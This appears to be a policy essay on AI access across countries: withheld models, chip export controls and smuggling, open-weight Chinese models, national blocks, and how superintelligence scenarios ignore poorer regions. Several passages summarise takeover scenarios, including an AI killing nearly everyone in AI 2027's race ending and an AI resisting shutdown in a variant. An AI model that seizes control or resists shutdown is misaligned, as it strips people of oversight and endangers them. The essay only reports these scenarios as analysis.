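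So far, others have caught up with withheld models fairly quickly. In 2019 OpenAI kept the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, from the public for nine months, but two Brown University researchers published their own version after six. Anthropic's Mythos preview kept its lead for about as long. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By September, an American AI company had reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was comparable to the Mythos preview at cyberattacks, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Anthropic had judged the preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

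A wait of a few months can still matter a great deal. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the complaint that export controls put the people who defend computer systems at a disadvantage.

AI companies also decide which countries to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China who had been connecting to its models anyway. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from excluded countries, wherever those companies were based.

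Some countries are missing from these lists only for a while. Anthropic opened its Claude website to people in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the European Union ten months later. The exclusion of China has lasted much longer, partly because the companies have little to gain by ending it. China's government blocks American chatbots, so OpenAI would gain few ordinary Chinese users by adding the country to its list.

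People get around these restrictions with foreign phone numbers, resellers and software that hides their location. The House committees cite federal investigators who found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models, then used the answers to reproduce the models' abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened limits on using their models' output to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*.

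### Chip controls since 2022

The longest-running American attempt to withhold AI concerns chips. The limits have moved several times, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chip-making equipment. Nvidia designs slower versions for China. |
| October 2023 | The ban expands to cover the slower versions. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20. |
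| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the government never enforces. |
| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration stops H20 sales, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, in return for 25%. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts the rental of chips abroad and adds license requirements for five more countries. |

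Chinese developers took advantage of early loopholes in US export limits. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The US government banned their sale to China in 2023.

Another loophole let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the best Nvidia chips, which they couldn't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license.

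Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they report what they do. A Malaysian company that wants its own chips may therefore have to wait for US approval, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia does not.

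Smuggling seems to be widespread. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this difference could be innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. The data are good evidence of large-scale evasion, though not of its exact size.

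The November rule has already been expensive for third parties. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

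It's unclear how long the rule will last in its present form. The administration announced it in the week of Trump's planned visit to China, while officials disagreed about chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The rule also leaves at least one large gap, because a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

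### How far behind Chinese models are

Four years of chip controls haven't left Chinese developers far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

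| Open-weight model | Country of developer | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

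Other measures give longer lags. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well it handles new problems. Raschka also notes that companies may have had better models privately before they released anything.

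These lags don't directly measure the effect of chip controls. No export ban limits Amazon's supply of chips, yet its best open-weight model was almost three times as far behind at release as Moonshot's. The lags also depend on which companies choose to publish their weights. And if Chinese developers learn partly from the answers of American models, they may easily stay close behind those models but struggle to overtake them.

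Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to give their models away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing the weights of Kimi K3 could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. A company short of chips can reach more users this way, because the users supply the chips.

Many of those users are American. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid the developers anything, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes the House committees' report.

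Republican committee chairmen attribute US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI to its price, easy customization and near-frontier performance. They compare it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Earlier in 2026, Washington debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

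Open weights are less useful to a country with few chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A user would need three servers with eight H100 chips each just to hold them in memory. A hospital in Malawi would probably have to rent such servers from a foreign company, which could cut off the hospital's access.

China could also stop supplying new models. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. China could not take back weights that people have already downloaded, but a model three months behind today would be 15 months behind in a year.

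### Governments that refuse foreign AI

In other cases the country that is behind keeps AI out. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on Italians' personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on April 28 after adding an age check, explaining more about how it used personal data, and giving people a way to object to that use.

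Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had little lasting effect. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around internet blocks.

Regulation can also delay AI without a ban. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the European Union until July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Such delays in Europe lasted weeks or months because the companies wanted the customers and the regulators had objections the companies could meet.

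China's refusal has lasted much longer. Its government blocks ChatGPT and other American chatbots, and since August 2023 companies have needed its approval before offering the public any AI that could influence opinion. Apple uses ChatGPT in iPhones elsewhere but chose Alibaba as its partner for iPhones sold in China. Some people in China get around the block, but most use Chinese models. The government wants control over what chatbots tell its citizens, and Chinese AI companies benefit from having less competition, so OpenAI couldn't end the block by adding an age check.

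China loses little by refusing American AI because its own is only months behind. A country without an AI industry would lose far more, but North Korea's long isolation suggests that such a loss might not persuade a country's rulers to change their policy.

Open weights could make refusal harder to enforce. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. A government can block a website, but it would have more trouble finding a file that people copy from phone to phone. The most capable models are currently far too large to run on a phone, so a government could still keep out the best AI by controlling data centers.

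### What ends an exclusion

| Case | Who excludes | What they withhold | How it leaks | Who pays | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | US government | A service | Rival models with similar abilities | Anthropic and all its customers | 19 days without access |
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic, later with the government | The most capable model | Rivals match it | Organizations not selected | About five months until an open model was comparable |
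| Country lists | AI companies | Services | Resellers, false accounts | Users in excluded countries | Years, for China |
| Chip controls | US government | Chips, now also rentals | Smuggling, foreign data centers | Chinese developers, Nvidia, Southeast Asian firms | Four years so far |
| Italy's order | Privacy regulator | A service | Tools for getting around blocks | Italian users, OpenAI | Four weeks |
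| China's block | Chinese government | Foreign services | Tools for getting around blocks | Chinese users, foreign companies | Years |

Both short bans hurt people the government had reason to listen to, and the company could end them by making concessions. The long exclusions mostly hurt outsiders, or people with a decent substitute. Chip controls fall in between. Nvidia loses sales and has influence in Washington, and the government has repeatedly loosened the controls without giving them up. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that exclusion lasts longest when the people excluded have no influence over whoever excludes them.

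The effect of withholding AI also depends on what is withheld. A company can switch off a service within hours and restore it just as fast. If a government stops chip sales, the chips already in the country keep working but gradually become obsolete. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back and can only withhold later models.

### Whether rivalry will keep eroding exclusion

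When the June order came out, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus pointed out that earlier American attempts to limit software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Competition is a good reason to expect limits on AI to fail too. A company that turns customers away may lose them to a rival, and a company behind the leader can attract users by giving its model away. The spread of Chinese models, including in the United States, fits this view.

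But rivals can only supply the capabilities they already have. For about five months after Anthropic announced the Mythos preview, no open-weight model seems to have matched its cyber capabilities. Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Competition could therefore keep the lag short but never eliminate it.

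Governments may also guard AI more closely as it becomes more powerful, and there were signs of this in 2026. In June the American government used export controls against a particular frontier model, the first known case according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. By November the government had extended its chip controls to cover rentals as well as sales. If China also restricts its best models, as it has reportedly considered doing, other countries would lose their main alternative to American ones.

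American policy doesn't yet look like a consistent strategy. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping its best models from Britain. Restrictions can also backfire. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, where they could help Chinese developers catch up.

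Both views could be right, since competition might spread each model within months while governments and companies withhold the newest one. How far such a delay sets users back depends on how fast AI improves. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

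A factor of 21 could decide whether a rival power can deter the leader or has to obey it. It might hardly matter to a clinic in Kenya, because a model that can diagnose nearly every illness is still very useful when a better one exists. So this kind of exclusion threatens the balance of power between countries more than it threatens basic welfare, as long as someone keeps supplying the second-best AI.

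That proviso could fail if the United States and China agreed to keep powerful models from everyone else, or if one company got so far ahead that it had no close rival. A bloc that tried to outgrow the rest of the world by blocking copying, as in Davidson's argument, would need to prevent leaks for many years. The American government took four years to restrict the rental of chips abroad, and smugglers still got large numbers of chips into China. But China has its own chip industry, skilled engineers and plenty of money. Excluding Mali, which has none of these, would be much easier.

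## What scenario writers assume about geography, and why

Few of the best-known scenarios of the world after superintelligence describe what would happen to a country like Mali. Most writers follow the United States and China until a government or an AI decides everyone's future. Official reports on AI and development compare countries in much more detail, but they only consider AI much less capable than superintelligence.

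### Six scenarios and their maps

Six works give a fair idea of how writers treat geography, although they aren't a random sample. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates a race between the United States and China month by month and gives it two endings. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies that no longer need workers will have little reason to look after them. *A History of the Future* (2025), which Laine wrote as L Rudolf L, is a narrative that runs to 2040.

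The other two are less like stories. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, models two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people and an "Agent World" in which it can replace them. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, held a contest for hopeful descriptions of the world in 2045.

| Work | Regions named | Can their outcomes differ? | Does the difference last? |
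|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Mostly invented zones | Clearly in two of twelve scenarios | Yes, in those two |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | US and China, others briefly | Until 2030 | No, almost everyone dies |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | US and China, others briefly | Yes, in power and wealth | American control does |
| Drago and Laine | States in general, compared with oil producers | Yes, depending on institutions | It could |
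| L Rudolf L | Mainly US and China | Yes | Separate states remain in 2040 |
| Sytsma | One advanced economy | No | The model can't tell |
| Future of Life Institute contest | US, EU, China, India, Africa, South America | Yes, within limits | The rules require poorer regions to be rising |

In most of Tegmark's aftermath scenarios, the whole planet has the same outcome. For example, an AI wipes out humanity or keeps a few people as zoo animals, or a surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research. In his "libertarian utopia", however, the Earth has separate zones for machines, for humans and for both. People in the human-only zones live much as they do now, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases, while the machine zones advance far beyond them. In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI runs the planet as a set of sectors with different ways of life, and people can move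 between them.

Both kinds of difference could last for thousands of years, but neither has much to do with which countries are rich today. Tegmark's zones show that regions could still differ under a shared superintelligence, but not whether Mali would catch up with France.

The contest's rules settled much of the geography in advance. Entrants had to describe a world in which AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America were quickly becoming major players. Places could still differ within those limits, as in *Peace Through Prophecy*, a winning entry in which some places try new institutions, such as policy based on prediction markets, before others do. But the rules excluded any world in which Africa had fallen permanently behind, so the entries are not evidence that writers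 think this unlikely.

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes, although Norway shows that good institutions can prevent this. Their argument therefore implies that countries could fare very differently. But it is mainly about the relationship between ordinary people and those in power, and the government of a country with no AI companies of its own might also have no AI revenue to share or hoard.

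### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues mention most of the world only in passing. When a newspaper reveals that the leading American AI may be out of control, European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In the slowdown ending, Russia later hints at countermeasures, while the Middle East, Africa and South America recognize "their growing irrelevance in global affairs".

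In the race ending of AI 2027, robot factories first fill special economic zones in the United States and China. Zones open around the world in late 2029, and poverty and most diseases disappear. The AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, so the differences between regions last only a couple of years.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys its American owners. By 2029 poverty is over "even in developing countries", thanks to a basic income and foreign aid. Robots alone couldn't end poverty that quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect factories to be making about a million robots a month by mid-2028. If output then doubled every year, they would have built about 32 million by the end of 2029, or one for every 260 people in the world. Most of the early robots also go to factories and construction sites, and the Pentagon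 gets first priority.

Transfers from rich countries could end extreme poverty, though. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Giving each of them the full $3 a day would cost under $900 billion a year, which a booming American economy could easily afford. The scenario's ending is therefore plausible, but it depends more on whether rich countries choose to be generous than on how quickly technology spreads. It also guarantees only a minimum income, so American incomes could still rise to a hundred times Mali's.

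The slowdown ending, the best-known scenario of a shared future, also includes a permanent gap between regions in who rules and who owns what. The gap is easy to miss because everyone has enough to live on. China's government falls in a coup that the American and Chinese AIs planned together, and countries join a federal world government that the United States clearly controls. The American AI has already secured property rights to most of the resources in space, which it intends for colonies of "Americans and their allies".

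### Scenarios with more countries in them

Some writers do put other regions at the center. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario in which private money for huge training facilities runs out and adoption takes years. In the same set of scenarios, European governments see a chance to catch up and announce large investments. *Europe 2031* follows a character in Brussels and puts AI computing capacity at 17.3 gigawatts in the United States and 1.4 in Europe, or about 12 times as much in the United States.

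Writers of general geopolitical scenarios sometimes go further. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) sorts countries into types, such as aging developed economies like Japan, Canada and Norway, and considers how each type would react in every scenario. It also leaves out scenarios it considers implausible, including one in which China fully replaces the United States as the dominant power.

This approach makes regional differences easy to describe because it excludes extreme outcomes and so keeps a world of many states with their own policies. The drawback is that a writer who takes superintelligence seriously can't assume those states will stay independent. Still, the approach shows that a scenario can cover many countries without a separate story for each one.

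### Official assessments of a new divergence

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, with Michael Muthukrishna as principal author, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). The title refers to the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025) defines the next divergence as a period of rising inequality between countries due to AI. According to UNDP, this divergence has already begun and will continue unless countries act decisively.

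Schellekens explains this with two gaps. The capability gap affects how much a country benefits from AI, since one with reliable power, fast internet and skilled people can use it to become richer and healthier. The vulnerability gap affects how much AI harms a country, since a poor one may have no money to retrain people who lose their jobs and no good records of who needs help. If the same countries are both less capable and more vulnerable, they will benefit less from AI and suffer more harm.

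Most of the figures behind this argument describe countries' starting points. Incomes in Singapore are nearly 200 times those in Afghanistan. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. China has nearly 70% of the world's AI patents. According to Schellekens, two in three people in some rich countries use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries.

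That last comparison, from UNDP, gives a ratio of about 13, whereas Microsoft's averages for the Global North and South give a ratio of less than two. Both can be right, because UNDP compares the extremes and Microsoft compares two very large groups. UNDP's ratio is more useful for understanding the poorest countries, but Microsoft's is a better guide to the situation of most people in the developing world.

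In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP expects AI to add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If a well-prepared country gained those two points and an unprepared one gained nothing, the income ratio between them would rise by about 22% in ten years. That would be a serious setback for a poor country, but it is much smaller than the fivefold gap in Latham-Proença's central case. UNDP describes AI that improves banks and hospitals, and its advice to governments covers the next three to five years.

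UNDP predicts divergence more firmly to the press than in its own summary. Schellekens told journalists in Geneva that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). The summary makes the more defensible claim that divergence is avoidable if governments invest in people, infrastructure and regulation. UNDP also says that poorer countries were catching up for much of the last half-century, but Kremer and colleagues found no general trend of this kind before about 1990.

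*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. Instead of answering directly, it compares countries on investment, performance and use, so it is less of a forecast than its title suggests.

In their numbers, countries differ much more in investment than in results. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese AI, though the Chinese government was expected to spend $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the AI computing power in a dataset that covers 10 to 20% of the world's total. Yet Israel, which ranks last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, is only 11 months behind the best American models.

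The poorest countries are furthest behind in using AI. In 2024, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI, while low-income countries, which have about 9% of the world's people, accounted for less than 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that poor countries might skip a stage of technology, as many skipped landlines, and use AI mainly through smartphones. That could improve access, but it would help much less with building an AI industry.

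The paper also describes the Trump administration's policy of seeking American "dominance through technology exports". If this policy succeeds, it will narrow the gap in access but could widen the gap in income, because much of the profit would go to the United States.

The economists mostly leave AGI out of their analysis. This is their most important omission, because AGI is the case in which incomes could diverge most. They cite Robin Hanson's estimate that growth would reach 45% a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, a country five years behind the leader would have less than a sixth of the leader's income.

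The official assessments and the scenarios mostly don't contradict each other, because they describe different stages of AI. UNDP expects gaps to widen with roughly the AI that exists now, and Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine poverty ending after superintelligence, so gaps could widen first and poverty end later. Few scenario writers consider a superintelligence that reaches some countries years before others, though Latham-Proença and Davidson do study that case.

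### Reasons the writers give

Sytsma is the most explicit about leaving geography out. The model has a single economy, with American population figures and parameters meant to suit advanced economies in general. It omits trade, the spread of technology between countries, and conflict. Sytsma acknowledges that it therefore can't show whether countries without AI agents would catch up by importing the technology or "permanently fall behind".

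Agent World's lead over Tool World is a poor forecast of a gap between regions, because two real countries would trade with each other and copy each other's methods. On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster and is three to four times as large by 2045, but a minority of explosive simulations pulls up that average. The median difference is 2.6 points, which over 20 years would make an economy about 1.7 times as large.

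Sytsma finds that economies in which AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World, while those above 90% are growing more than 30 percentage points a year faster than it by 2045. If the same pattern held between countries, a country that adopted AI agents halfway might get much less than half the benefit, though this depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

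Other writers have purposes that make geography secondary. Tegmark wanted readers to think about which future they would prefer. The Future of Life Institute wanted hopeful worlds, and it's hard to be hopeful about a world where a continent stays poor. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to show one plausible path to superintelligence in concrete detail. They wrote their scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, restarting many times until they found the story plausible.

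They also give a partial reason for concentrating on two countries. In their story, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and China has about 12% in 2026. If the outcome depends on who builds superintelligence first, the other countries, with less than a fifth of the computing power between them, can do little to change it. This is a good reason to leave Nigeria out of the account of how superintelligence arrives, but not out of the account of what happens afterwards, since about four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China.

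In a note on the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote so little about what the Chinese AI wanted from the final world because "it didn't seem important". They are probably right, since everyone is dead by that point. The same reasoning would be much weaker for the slowdown ending, in which billions of people still live under different governments.

### Reasons they leave unstated

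The remaining explanations are inferences from how the scenarios look, and none of the writers has confirmed them.

Many writers classify futures by who is in control. Tegmark's summary of his twelve scenarios records whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, and whether they are in control, safe and happy. Each question gets one answer for the whole planet. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's later variant of its *AI 2027*, changes how close the rival companies are and how an AI behaves when its developers try to shut it down. Both changes affect who ends up in control. This is a sensible way to think about the risk of losing control of AI, but Mali could fare very differently in two worlds with the same ruler.

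A single storyline is also much easier to write. If the world can end up rich, poor or extinct, a writer has three endings to consider. If each of five regions can separately end up rich, poor or under foreign rule, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A writer wouldn't need to cover them all, because the AI Futures Project's method of changing a couple of assumptions would work for geography too. For example, someone could keep the plot of the slowdown ending and change only whether the foreign aid arrives.

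Some writers may think regional differences would be too brief to matter. The timeline of *AI 2027* makes this view natural, since less than three years pass between the first superhuman AI researcher and the settlement of the solar system. A ten-year adoption lag would outlast the story, so the writer must either shorten the lag drastically or leave the slower countries behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly shorten it, with one sentence about aid. Even if they are right about the speed, people can still die because of a brief gap.

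Finally, scenario writers work in a few places. Kokotajlo's group is in Berkeley, RAND has its headquarters in Santa Monica, and Tegmark teaches near Boston. European organizations wrote the scenarios about Europe, and UNDP's Asia-Pacific office produced the warning about divergence. Schellekens complains that the debate focuses on what AI can do and "not enough on where it is doing it".

This pattern fits the idea that people write about the places they know, but only weakly supports it. UNDP's regional office exists to promote development in its region, and Berkeley is close to the companies that build the most advanced AI, so each group would have good reason to choose its subject anyway. A better test would be whether writers from Lagos or Dhaka who expect superintelligence soon also describe one outcome for everyone. If they did, location would be a poor explanation of the pattern.

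### Outcomes that regions would really share

A single outcome is a good assumption for some futures and a bad one for others.

| Outcome | What every region would share | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everything that matters | Timing, briefly |
| An AI takes control but people survive | Loss of control | How the AI uses each place |
| World government | A highest authority | Taxes, aid, ownership and influence |
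| A worldwide limit on AI | The limit, if governments enforce it | Who gets access below the limit |
| People keep control in many separate states | Access to some AI, probably | Almost everything else |

Human extinction is the clearest case in which location would stop mattering. An AI that wanted to remove human opposition would have no reason to spare a continent, and in the race ending of "AI 2027", drones hunt down even people in bunkers and on submarines. Location matters only briefly before that. The AI fills the special economic zones and parts of the ocean first, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, so some people would lose their surroundings a few months before others.

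If an AI took control and left people alive, people everywhere would lose the power to decide their future, but their living conditions could still vary by region. An AI that needed copper might clear parts of Zambia and Chile and ignore places with nothing it could use.

A world government, like Bostrom's singleton, could still treat regions unequally. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 has one world government under American control, and a reader in Beijing or Bamako might see that outcome differently from a reader in Washington.

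How much the omission matters therefore depends on how likely each outcome is. Someone almost certain that superintelligence will kill everyone can reasonably ignore regional differences and work on preventing that. But someone who puts the risk at 20% still has to say what happens in the other 80%, which may consist mostly of worlds with several governments or with one government that favors some regions over others.

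Geography may be easiest to overlook in scenarios where AI is limited. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks should happen instead of the events in *AI 2027*. In this scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

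The agreement depends on controlling chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, all the companies and factories that can design or make AI chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments would tell them to supply only licensed customers, send inspectors to check, and trace existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide.

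This could make the world much safer, but it would also let two governments keep a regional gap open for more than a decade. Kokotajlo's group instead recommends a deal among all the major powers, with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. These might well include a company in India or Brazil. Mali is not a major power and has no such company, so its access to chips would depend on getting a license from Washington and Beijing.
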